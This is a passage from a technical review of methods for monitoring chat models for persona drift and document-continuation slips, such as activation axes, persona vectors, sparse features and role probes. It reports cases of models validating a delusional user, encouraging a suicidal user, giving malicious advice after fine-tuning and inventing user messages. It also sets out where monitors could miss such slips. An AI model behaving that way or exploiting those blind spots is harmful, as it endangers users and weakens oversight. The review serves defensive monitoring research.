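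Anthropic's summary says therapy and philosophy conversations cause models to "steadily drift away", which suggests that drift builds from turn to turn, but the regression gives more weight to the current message. Both can be true if users escalate, as the simulated ones often did. The pace may also depend on the model. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that emotional users could push a small Gemma model into a theatrical manner at once, whereas a small Llama model moved into it over several turns.

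### The link to harmful answers

A low score matters more if it predicts something a developer would want to prevent. Lu and colleagues tested this in two-turn conversations. The first turn combined one of the 275 role prompts with one of ten harmless questions, giving 2,750 openings. For the second turn, they followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one per run, such as a question about running a ransomware attack. That makes about 1.2 million conversations per model, if they ran the full set on each.

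Lower scores on the first reply went with a larger share of harmful answers in the second turn. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between openings.

Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while replies far from it did in some roles but not in others. Lu and colleagues give the example of *angel* and *demon*, roles that are about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gives harmful answers more often.

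An angel and a demon can get the same score because a projection keeps only one coordinate of an activation. In a space with just two coordinates, likeness to the Assistant and benevolence, the angel might be at (2, 9) and the demon at (2, −9). The axis is the direction (1, 0), so both score 2. Their difference in benevolence is at right angles to the axis and doesn't affect the score. The axis runs from the average of all the roles to the Assistant, so there is no reason to expect it to separate good roles from bad ones. After a low reading, a developer would need at least one more measurement to tell whether the character is harmful.

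The experiment is limited evidence about natural drift. The role prompts caused the low scores, and if they stayed in the conversation for the second turn, they could also have caused the harmful answers directly. In that case, the correlation would show that some role prompts both lower the score and produce harm, but not that the score provides information that reading the prompt would not. The experiment also used the same roles that Lu and colleagues used to build the axis, so it did not test unfamiliar characters.

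The paper's longer case studies are closer to what a monitor would face. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of machine consciousness. Qwen began with hedged answers, and its score fell as the user pushed back. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was at the low end of the axis and told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama's score declined slowly as it took on the role of a special companion, and it finally encouraged a user who was hinting at suicide. A per-turn alarm would have had several turns to act. But these are a few selected conversations, and they don't include conversations where the score fell and nothing bad happened.

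OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a related pattern in models that became broadly misaligned through fine-tuning. The internal feature whose activity fell most compared with control models was one OpenAI calls an "assistant persona" latent. This result comes from different models and a different way of finding directions, and it supports the general connection between losing the Assistant persona and causing harm.

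### Base models and base-model-like text

The Assistant is at the high end of the axis, and the low end is the average of several hundred characters, all played by a chat model answering questions. The low end does not represent the raw base model.

The base model has much the same axis. Lu and colleagues took the text that the Gemma chat model had written for every role, ran it through Gemma's base model, and repeated the analysis. The base model's PC1 had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's, and the default Assistant again fell at one end. The vectors for individual roles matched even more closely, with similarities above 0.99. Because the base model was reading the chat model's answers rather than writing its own, this shows that it distinguishes these characters in the same way when reading, but not where its own writing would fall on the axis. The early trait directions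 in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* are consistent with the base model having such an axis.

They then steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with axes taken from the chat versions. They gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. As they steered towards the Assistant end, more completions described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer mentioned a religious purpose. The speakers also became friendlier and more helpful. So in base models the Assistant end of the axis corresponds to helpful people, and post-training seems to have added the association with being an AI.

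A low score therefore means only that the model is behaving unlike the Assistant, not that it is behaving like a base model. A chat model that has reverted to continuing documents could produce almost any score, depending on the document. A ghost story might score low. A page of advice from a careers consultant could well score high, and so might a technical manual, because technical requests reliably keep models near the Assistant end. If so, the axis would miss some of the clearest cases of base-model-like generation.

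There appears to be no published test of the score on such text. Lu and colleagues didn't run one, and related work covers only parts of the question. Danilov and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B the opening of a story without asking it to write one, which is fairly close to document continuation. A feature they associate with immersed, in-character writing was active in all of these samples, compared with 4% of ordinary Assistant replies. Amplifying that feature also moved the model towards the role-play end of a similarly built axis. This suggests that continued fiction would score low, but they used their axis to measure the effects of steering and don't report where the stories themselves fall on it. Fiction is also the easiest case because it has characters, which notebook metadata lacks.

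G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared a chat model processing its own replies with the same model processing ordinary web text. They found a large difference in how uncertain the model was about the next token, but did not project activations from either kind of text onto the Assistant Axis. Activations from a model that has slipped may also differ from those in the web-text condition, because it is writing the document rather than reading it.

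The evidence is equally indirect for slips in which the model writes the user's part. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) derives a direction for the user's role from varied dialogues. Directions for typical assistant traits, such as accommodating and cooperative, mostly point away from it, so an invented user message might slightly lower the Assistant Axis score. But the similarities are modest, and the directions for a few traits, including patient and deferential, point towards the user's role.

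Researchers could test this directly with little effort by having an open chat model continue many kinds of documents, scoring each kind separately against ordinary replies, and repeating the test inside a properly formatted conversation. If code, manuals and advice pages scored like ordinary Assistant replies, developers would know to use another signal for this kind of slip.

### Models and users outside the tests

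All of the drift results come from three open models with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none is a frontier model. All three are dense models, which use every parameter to process each token, and none did extended reasoning before answering (Qwen 3 can, but Lu and colleagues turned this off). Many current systems are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and many write long chains of reasoning that may not sound like the Assistant. A developer of a reasoning model would have to decide whether to score the reasoning, the final answer or both, and would need a separate baseline for each.

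The users were also simulated. People checked the transcripts for naturalness, and using three models as users reduces the risk that one model's quirks produced the results. But the instructions limited most messages to two sentences and told the simulated user to keep the conversation going, whereas real users ramble, change the subject and leave. Lu and colleagues call for a study with human participants, particularly to check the trend towards drift. Language is another limitation, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that the direction differs between languages.

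Using a straight line is also an assumption. Lu and colleagues think it is probably flawed, because a model may represent parts of its persona nonlinearly, or store them in its weights without their appearing clearly in the activations. Their list of roles is incomplete, and their set of directions in which a persona can vary may be incomplete too. If the Assistant occupies a limited region of the space, a model can leave that region by moving perpendicular to the line and still have a normal score.

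## Persona vectors and sparse features

A model playing an angel can get the same low score on the Assistant Axis as one playing a demon, so the score doesn't show which persona the model has adopted. A developer worried about a particular trait, such as flattery or malice, can measure it directly with a persona vector, an activation direction for that trait. Sparse autoencoders give more detail by splitting each activation into many learned directions.

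### Extracting a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and later work mostly reuses their method. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Given a trait's name and a short description, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. Each pair has one prompt instructing the model to show the trait and one instructing it to suppress the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Half of the questions are used to build the vector and half to test it.

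The first group should contain only responses that show the trait, and the second only responses that lack it. If a model refuses to play the part, its refusal can't count as an example. In the formula Lambert gives, the vector is a difference of average activations, like the Assistant Axis:

v = (average of responses with the trait) − (average of responses without it).

A persona vector depends on the layer it is extracted from, so developers usually use the layer where adding the vector changes behaviour most. When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B at five layers, layer 20 gave an average trait score of 71.4, and none of the other four exceeded 56.9.

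Suppose, for illustration, that activations have only two numbers. Two flattering responses average (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two plain ones average (1, 2) and (3, 2). The group averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so

v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4).

The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The flattering group projects to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 and the plain group to 2.8. A monitor might set its threshold halfway between them, at 5.3. A new response at (4, 6) scores 7.2 and raises an alarm, while one at (3, 3) scores 4.2 and does not.

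A monitor can take this projection before the model starts writing. According to Lambert, the projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the response will show the trait. If the conversation has already pulled the model out of character, the monitor could then stop the response before it begins. This early projection can't reliably catch a slip that begins halfway through an answer, so detecting those slips requires a projection at every token.

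### Which traits a developer can extract

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried the recipe on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They added each vector to the model's activations at increasing strengths and had gpt-oss-20b score the answers. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains at most 10 points from it. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. A trait is intractable if it starts below 70 and its score barely changes, or if the model doesn't produce usable examples of it.

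| Traits | Qwen3-8B (natural / steerable / intractable) | gpt-oss-20b (natural / steerable / intractable) |
|---|---|---|
| Manner as a clinician (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General manner and personality (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Manner as a primary school teacher (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Manner as an agent doing tasks (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The gpt-oss-20b figures for general manner add up to 18 because the model refused to produce any examples of "evil".

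The results are encouraging for monitoring sycophancy, hallucination and sarcasm, which were steerable in both models. Natural traits, such as patience and resourcefulness, nearly describe the Assistant itself, so a monitor would have to look for a fall in them. Zeng and colleagues only steered upwards, but Feng and colleagues also subtracted their vectors, which lowered the trait scores for calm from 96.1 to 54.8 and for dependable from 93.5 to 68.9. Subtracting the direction for a default trait can therefore have a large effect on behaviour even when adding more of it does nothing.

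Better safety training may make it harder to get examples of the behaviour a developer most wants to detect, such as answers that show the trait "evil". Zeng and colleagues therefore extracted the "evil" vector from AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public fine-tune of the same model with weaker safeguards. Adding that vector to the original model raised its evil score to about 62 at the best setting, though scores varied enormously between answers. In some runs, the model identified in its written reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course. A developer could also take a vector for monitoring from a related model, as long as the two models remain similar enough internally.

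These experiments all test steering rather than detection. Adding a vector can reliably produce flattery even if ordinary replies also vary along that direction because of their topic or length. Neither study reports how often a projection would flag a normal reply. Zeng and colleagues also note that gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers in half of the audit.

The full search over layers and strengths took about ten hours per trait on one GPU for Qwen3-8B and nearly thirteen for gpt-oss-20b. Using the finished vector takes almost no time by comparison.

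### Overlapping vectors

When a monitor tracks several traits, a change in one will also change the scores of any others whose vectors overlap with it. In the two-number example, suppose sarcasm has the direction (1, 0), whose cosine similarity with flattery is 0.6. A plain response at (2, 2) that becomes much more sarcastic might move to (7, 2). Its flattery score would then be 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.8, which is above the threshold, although the response moved only in the sarcasm direction.

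Feng and colleagues describe their ten personality vectors, one for each end of the Big Five dimensions, as approximately orthogonal. But the vectors for nervous and careless had a positive cosine similarity, which the researchers attribute to texts that describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy. A monitor for carelessness might therefore react to a reply that is only anxious. The researchers tested independence more directly by steering a model to be outgoing while varying how compassionate it was. Its agreeableness score changed by as much as 7.4 points, while its extraversion score changed by at most 1.2. This is good evidence that those two traits are independent, but it doesn't show that nervous and careless are as independent.

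Trait directions can share a lot of structure even when their average similarity is modest, because positive and negative similarities cancel. In other models, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports a mean cosine similarity between traits of 0.078 in Gemma-3-27B, 0.090 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.146 in Qwen3.5-27B and 0.215 in Qwen3.5-9B. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) computed directions for 385 traits and found a mean similarity of only 0.003 over all 73,920 pairs, yet a single component accounted for 36.6% of the variation among them. With the same number of random directions in a space of that size, a single component would account for well under 1%. Many of the traits must therefore lie partly along one shared line, with some pointing in opposite directions.

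The practical effect is that a long list of trait monitors may amount to only a few measurements. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, projected activations onto eight vectors at every step while models answered exam questions. The vectors stood for roles in reasoning, such as planner, explorer and verifier. To count how many independent directions the eight vectors covered, they used the effective rank,

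r = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²),

where each p is the share of the variation that lies along one independent direction. Eight equal shares give r = 8, and putting everything in one direction gives r = 1. The four models came out between 1.85 and 3.74.

Herrmann and colleagues then ran a control that persona monitoring studies should also use. They tried to predict whether the model's answer was right from its projections onto the named vectors, and then from its projections onto eight random directions. The named vectors did not clearly do better. The researchers also had another model label each paragraph of reasoning with the role it displayed. The strongest projection predicted the label better than simple frequency in only two of the four models. The study examined reasoning roles rather than persona slips, but the same caution applies to persona monitoring. A score that predicts bad replies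 may reflect something general about the activations rather than the trait the vector is named after.

Traits can also interfere with each other in behaviour. Zeng and colleagues added pairs of vectors to Qwen3-8B, and in 40 of the 171 pairs, each trait was much weaker than when its vector was added alone. Both traits were steerable in all 40 pairs. A threshold set on examples of one trait at a time may not suit a model that is drifting in two ways at once.

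### Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. For an activation x, it finds

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a fixed starting point, each d is a learned direction, and each f is zero or positive. A feature is one direction together with its strength f, and for any given token nearly all the strengths are zero.

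In the sarcasm example, a projection attributed part of the shift to flattery. An autoencoder that had learned both directions, with b at the plain average, could write the same activation as

(7, 2) = (2, 2) + 5 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0.6, 0.8),

which leaves the flattery feature at exactly zero. Real dictionaries are messier. Autoencoders often split one concept across several features, so a monitor that reads only one of them can miss cases that its siblings would catch.

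Training produces tens of thousands or even millions of features that nobody chose in advance, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to.

### The toxic persona feature

The best-known feature associated with a changed character comes from an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect car maintenance advice. The fine-tuned models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

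To find what had changed inside the model, they trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its pre-training data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and identified the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour.

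The strongest of these, which was tenth in the ranking, is the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents, it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their malicious behavior. The change in its activity separated every malicious model from every well-behaved one across the fine-tuning topics tested. Wang and colleagues had used nine of the malicious models to rank the features, which makes this separation a little less surprising.

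More impressively, the feature responded early. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although their tests of behaviour found no malicious answers at that level. Malicious answers first appeared in the tests at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

This evidence is averaged over prompts and concerns a model that has changed permanently, not a single conversation going wrong. Wang and colleagues report that the feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona, so it may be useful at runtime too. But a feature that responds to villains' speech in documents would probably also respond when a novelist asks for a villain's dialogue.

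It would also miss some bad characters. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and models trained on subtly wrong advice showed more in a feature for understatement. A monitor would need to watch the group of features, not just the most famous one. Fine-tuning may also change the model's ability to represent characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that in a model trained on insecure code, the activations for different persona prompts varied along fewer directions than in the original. After heavy fine-tuning, a developer would be wise to check that old vectors and features still represent what they did before.

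### Immersive Simulation Mode

Danilov and colleagues looked for features that distinguish the Assistant from other speakers within one unchanged model, which is closer to what a runtime monitor needs. They built 42,500 samples with Gemma-3-4B, each with a 50-token reply.

For the Assistant setting, they took 100 everyday messages and rewrote each to express each of 25 emotions towards the model, the user and a third party in turn, which gives 7,500 samples. The role-play setting repeats this with four characters, for 30,000 samples: Jamy, a janitor in a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog named Poppy. In the remaining 5,000 samples, the user asks for a story in which a character feels one of the emotions.

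They read features at three layers, at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I". Tens of thousands of features were active there at each layer, so they filtered them in several steps:

- They dropped features that were active in too few samples (under 40% for tokens between turns, 60% for pronouns).
- They dropped features that were about equally active in every setting.
- For features at the tokens between turns, they reworded the instructions and dropped any feature that depended on the exact wording.
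- They steered the model with each remaining feature and kept it only if the effect on the text was consistent.

Only 108, 225 and 196 features remained at the three layers. A language model judged the steering effects, and its judgments matched a human's in 92% of cases.

Two of the surviving features, 4360 and 133, seem to switch the model between answering as a detached Assistant and writing from inside a character. Danilov and colleagues call the second state Immersive Simulation Mode. When they suppressed feature 133 during a story request, the model began with "Okay, here's a short story about", as an assistant would. When they amplified it, the model answered even a question about its name with literary narration. They later found a similar feature, 101460, in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of samples in which each feature fired at least once.

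| Setting | Gemma 4360 | Gemma 133 | Llama 101460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Janitor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| English teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% | 99.8% |
| Factory robot | 90.8% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Dog | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Story continued from an opening | 20.5% | 100% | 85.8% |

Feature 4360 acts as a trigger and fires on only 1–3% of tokens. Feature 133 stays active through stretches of a character's speech, which makes it the better candidate for continuous monitoring. It is weakest on Jane, the character whose style is closest to the Assistant's. It could miss a model that slipped into the role of a helpful teacher more than half the time.

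If every Assistant sample counted as normal, feature 133 would have a per-response false positive rate of 4.3%. A higher threshold would probably reduce this. When the feature fired in the Assistant setting, its peak averaged 68, compared with 202 to 341 in the other settings, but these averages don't show how much the individual values overlap.

Some of those firings may be real slips. The feature was active in 23% of Assistant samples in which the user expressed stress and 16% of those in which the user was angry. In one playful example, a user called the model a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle an argument about a shared drive, and the reply opened with a stage direction in which the model adjusted its digital spectacles. The stress example is much less clear. The user was struggling to choose a yoga mat, and the model told them to take a deep breath before discussing mats,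 which most developers would accept. Without human labels for which replies had slipped, the 23% can't be read as a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

Danilov and colleagues also ran a small test of ten-turn conversations, with another model playing the user. Twelve conversations began with emotional prompts and twelve with neutral ones. In the emotional group, Gemma's feature 133 was high from the first turn and averaged 72% of its role-play level. Llama's feature started at zero and reached its role-play level by the fourth turn. Both features stayed close to zero in the neutral group. Gemma's feature was high from the start partly because the emotional prompts were chosen from ones that had already activated it. The difference between the models is still real, since Llama's feature never fired in any single-turn Assistant sample.

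Llama's pattern is easier for a monitor to handle because it leaves a few turns in which to act. A feature can also be active without a visible slip. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals instead of becoming theatrical.

### From characters to documents

To build a persona vector, a developer must name the trait in advance and get the model to display it, so they won't have a vector for a kind of slip they didn't foresee. A sparse autoencoder might already contain a feature for it, but somebody has to train the autoencoder and then find the feature among thousands. Danilov and colleagues chose Gemma-3-4B partly because it was one of the few recent models with official autoencoders. Comparing two models can shorten the search. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without their test for malice, the toxic persona feature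 and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100.

Neither method was designed to detect base-model-like generation. A persona vector contrasts two ways of answering a user, so a high or low sycophancy score would be meaningless for text that isn't an answer, such as notebook metadata.

The closest candidate is the story work, especially the bottom row of the table, where the model continued a story nobody had asked it to write. Feature 133 fired in all of these samples. Feature 4360 fired in only a fifth of them and seems to respond mainly to a user's request for fiction.

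The features that disappeared in stories may be even more useful. Danilov and colleagues identified several that give a speaker the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or reassuring the user. On average, these fired in 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples, but in no more than about 2% of stories. The pattern was the same in Llama. The model apparently keeps part of the Assistant persona when it role-plays a character, but not when it writes a character in a story. If this holds more widely, a monitor could check for both immersion and the Assistant's habits. Immersion with those habits still present would suggest persona drift, while immersion without them would suggest that the model is writing a story. If both were absent, the model might be continuing a document with no characters.

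That last case is a guess, because all of the story samples were fiction. The Assistant features also came from emotional conversations, and a feature that makes the model validate a user's feelings could well be inactive during a normal answer about Python. Many of the readings came from tokens between turns, so they may not reveal a slip that begins partway through a reply.

The document-continuation test is missing for these features, as it is for the Assistant Axis. It would have to record the activations of both groups of features at each token and compare them with activations in ordinary replies on the same subjects. It would also need to include stories that users asked for, because feature 133 fires on those too, even though they aren't slips.

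## Probes for who the model takes to be speaking

A developer who already has examples of what a monitor should catch can train a probe on them instead of searching thousands of features. Training finds a direction that separates the examples. Researchers have built such probes to read a speaker's role from a chat model's activations, for example whether a token looks like the user's text, the assistant's answer or the assistant's private reasoning.

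### Training a linear probe

A linear probe adds a constant b to the weighted sum w·h of an activation h, and the logistic function turns the resulting score z into a probability p:

z = w·h + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and a probe for assistant text has weights (1, −1) and constant −1. A token with activation (3, 1) gets z = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so p = 0.73. A token with activation (1, 2) gets z = 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so p = 0.12.

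An optimiser fits w and b to activations with known labels by minimising the average of −log p(correct label), which is low when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. This loss usually includes a penalty for large weights, because an activation has thousands of entries and a probe with that many weights can fit chance patterns in a small training set. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

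With more than two labels, the probe learns separate weights for each, and the probability of role r is

p(r) = exp(zᵣ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

The K probabilities always add up to 1, even for a token that fits none of the roles.

This procedure doesn't ensure that the probe learns what a label means. In ordinary chat logs, role tags and writing style go together, so the probe could rely on either. Reasoning, for example, appears inside reasoning tags and often begins "The user wants". This matters for a slip detector because, during a slip, the tag still marks the turn as the assistant's while the text sounds like someone else.

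### The same text in five roles

To separate the effect of tags from that of style, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages from pre-training data, each 1,024 tokens long. They wrapped each passage separately in a model's own tags for the system message, the user, reasoning, the assistant's answer and tool output (text that a program or website returns to an agent). An advert for a beginners' barbecue class, for example, would appear once in each role. This gave 1,250 sequences per model, or about 1.28 million tokens.

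They trained one probe per layer to predict a token's role from its activation. They left out the tag tokens, so each probe had to learn how a tag changes the activations of the text inside it. For every token, each probe gives a probability for each role.

A probe could still have inferred the speaker from the text's position. In many reasoning models, the final answer follows a block of reasoning, so assistant text comes later in the sequence. To control for this, Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block, then added matching filler to the start of the other copies.

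*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a later study of prompt injection, used the same recipe on newer Qwen and Gemma models. It fit the probes on 630 documents and kept another 70 for validation.

### What the probes read in a conversation

Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new web text and could identify roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data. Their detailed example is a two-turn conversation in which gpt-oss-20b gives advice on growing tomatoes. They ran the conversation through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table shows the average probability that the middle-layer probe assigned to each text's original role.

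| Text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, scored as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant's answers, scored as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages, scored as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The tags made little difference. The probe was trained on copies of the same text that differed only in their tags, so it can't have learned conversational style from that data. Yet text that sounds like reasoning moves the activations in the same direction as reasoning tags do, and when the style and the tag conflict, the style has the larger effect. The model apparently infers who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds.

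Because one conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models. Each model wrote the assistant replies that the probe scored. Even inside tool tags, the assistant's text scored 85% to 98% as assistant, and the user's text scored 76% to 88% as user. Ye and colleagues add in their online account that a linear probe separated user from assistant text well in every model they tested, but that reasoning could be separated less often.

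The system role is less useful for monitoring. In gpt-oss-20b, early text scored close to 100% as system even without tags, while a real system prompt inserted at token 100 scored only 5%. A monitor could leave this role out to avoid mistaking an early position for a change of speaker.

The choice of layer also matters. Mogford's independent replication on gpt-oss-20b found the same effect of style, but it was about 87% at layer 8 and 67% at layer 12, the layer Ye and colleagues used. A co-author of the original paper commented there that the probe's directions are downstream measurements of the model's sense of role, not the vector that causes its behaviour. A monitor can still use these measurements if they change reliably when the model slips, but steering the model would require the causal vector.

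Some evidence suggests that these readings predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of the system and user readings, taken before the model wrote anything, predicted which instruction it would follow with an AUC of 0.74. Token count scored 0.59, and a control with shuffled labels scored 0.52.

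### Watching the assistant's own turn

These results suggest a way to detect slips. During the assistant's turn, software would read the probe's "assistant" probability at each new token and raise an alarm if it stayed low. There seems to be no published test of this proposal. Ye and colleagues ask whether a mismatch between the tagged role and the measured role could flag malicious text entering a model. The detector would make the same comparison on text the model is writing.

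The detector depends on the model's tendency to infer the speaker from the style of the text more than from the role tags. If the probe followed the tags, its output would be "assistant" throughout the assistant's turn, however the text sounded.

The fall has to be sustained because single tokens are unreliable. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "The" without a space before it strongly raises the reasoning score, since reasoning blocks often begin that way, while the same word in mid-sentence does not. Averaging over recent tokens reduces this noise but delays the alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that normal text scores 0.95 as assistant, an invented user message scores 0.10, and the alarm threshold is an average of 0.5 over the last 20 tokens. After n tokens of the invented message, the average is

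(0.95 × (20 − n) + 0.10 × n) / 20,

which first drops below 0.5 at n = 11. The message that led Claude Code to publish Dwyer's draft is about 14 tokens long, so the alarm would sound just before "Please deploy". A message as short as "Yes, please commit" would never trigger it. A five-token window would respond after three tokens, at the cost of more false alarms.

The role that gains probability also helps identify the problem. A rise in the probability of "user" suggests that the model is inventing a user message, and a rise in "tool" may mean that it is making up a tool's output. The monitor must account for which part of the turn it is reading, because text in the reasoning block should score as reasoning. It would also need to allow for requested changes of voice, since a good draft of a text message to someone's landlord will sound like a user.

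The closest published test covers the reverse case, in which a model is supposed to play the user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* projected each of Qwen 3.5 9B's messages in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages onto the user-role direction. The projection fell over the course of the conversation under all four kinds of prompt. In a separate set of 3,150 tutoring conversations, higher projections correlated with closer resemblance to real users (0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for length).

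So a role signal can track the gradual loss of an assigned role. But nobody labelled which messages had slipped, so the study gives no detection rate. It also suggests a problem for the proposed detector. A model playing the user tends to sound like an assistant, whereas the user text in Ye and colleagues' tests came from people. If a model invents a user message in that assistant-like style, the "assistant" score might barely drop.

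Base-model-like generation is a worse problem. The probe learned the assistant role from web text inside assistant tags. If a chat model starts continuing a web page during its own turn, its output closely resembles those training examples, so the probe should label it "assistant". One of the two conditions for accepting a probe was that it label new web text in assistant tags this way. The detector might still respond to a document with a strong voice, such as a forum question, but it would probably miss notebook metadata.

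Persona drift doesn't fit the categories well either. There is no role for "another character", so if a model began to talk like a mystic, the probe would divide its probability among the existing roles and might still assign most of it to the assistant.

### Designing a direct probe for document continuation

Detecting base-model-like generation requires a probe trained on a different distinction, whether the model is answering someone or continuing a document. No such probe seems to have been published. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest, with probes trained on a million tokens of memorised text and a million tokens of other text, but memorised text is a small part of what base models write. The labels also came from a single activation inside the model, so the probes may have learned to reproduce that activation's classifications, including the wrong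 ones.

Work by G. and Lindsey gives some reason to think a direct probe could succeed. They examined how Llama 3.1 70B represents eight measures of uncertainty and surprise about tokens. On web text, the chat model represented seven of the eight along directions similar to the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. On its own replies, the similarities were all slightly negative.

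In the same study, G. and Lindsey also kept the model and the chat format fixed and replaced the assistant's turns with another model's replies. The directions for the model's own text and for the other model's text were nearly as different as in the original comparison. A probe trained to distinguish the model's replies from pasted web pages could therefore succeed by learning who wrote the text. Such a probe might miss a real slip, because the model then writes the document itself.

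Both classes should therefore consist of text the model generated. If only one class were generated without a chat template, a probe could separate the classes by the missing template. It would be better to put the first few lines of a document at the start of a properly formatted assistant turn, let the model continue, and keep only the tokens it wrote. The ordinary replies should also begin with a few borrowed words, so that the probe can't separate the classes by the presence of borrowed text. Some continuations will return to answering the user, and people would have to mark where.

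Format is another confound. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes to tell whether Llama 3.1 8B was reading a test question or an ordinary request. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual chat, appeared to work very well, but it classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were laid out like benchmark questions. Training on all four combinations of purpose and layout reduced this to 7.2%. The test examples came from the same four datasets as the training examples, so the improvement may not carry over to an unfamiliar layout.

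A probe for document continuation needs the same four-way design:

| | Looks like a chat reply | Looks like a document |
|---|---|---|
| Model is answering the user | Ordinary answer | Article or code the user requested |
| Model is continuing a document | Continued chat log or advice column | Continued web page or notebook |

Each topic should appear in all four cells, because otherwise the probe might learn to classify recipes as normal and court records as slips. For tomatoes, the four texts could be an answer about watering, a requested article, a continued gardening column and a continued seed catalogue.

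Quoted documents belong in the top right cell, because an assistant that reads a file back to the user is still answering, even though it is writing document text. Pasted documents should also appear in user messages equally often in both classes, or the probe could use their presence as a shortcut.

Letting the model label its own text would be risky. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. The model gave a probability of about 85% to 88% for its own summaries and a similar probability for a base model's. It almost never attributed human-written or memorised text to itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 14 models could detect that someone had replaced an assistant turn. The best model reached an AUC of 0.80, and models rarely mentioned such changes unless asked.

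The finished probe should also beat simple alternatives. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions at the same layer. Another control is a probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, a probe on the model's internal state predicted which of three approaches suited a user's post with 65.4% accuracy, but one on the input embeddings reached 59.9%. If a developer can detect slips almost as well from the words alone, the activations may not be needed.

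The strictest test would leave one kind of document, such as notebooks, out of the probe's training data. If the probe still detected notebooks, it would have learned something about continuation, and not just what its training documents look like.

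## Entropy and likelihood shifts in the output

Some signals need no training, unlike a probe for document continuation, which would need labelled examples. Post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. If a chat model slips back towards behaving like its base model, these probabilities may shift back. Monitoring software could measure their entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens. It could also check how likely the base model would have been to write the same tokens.

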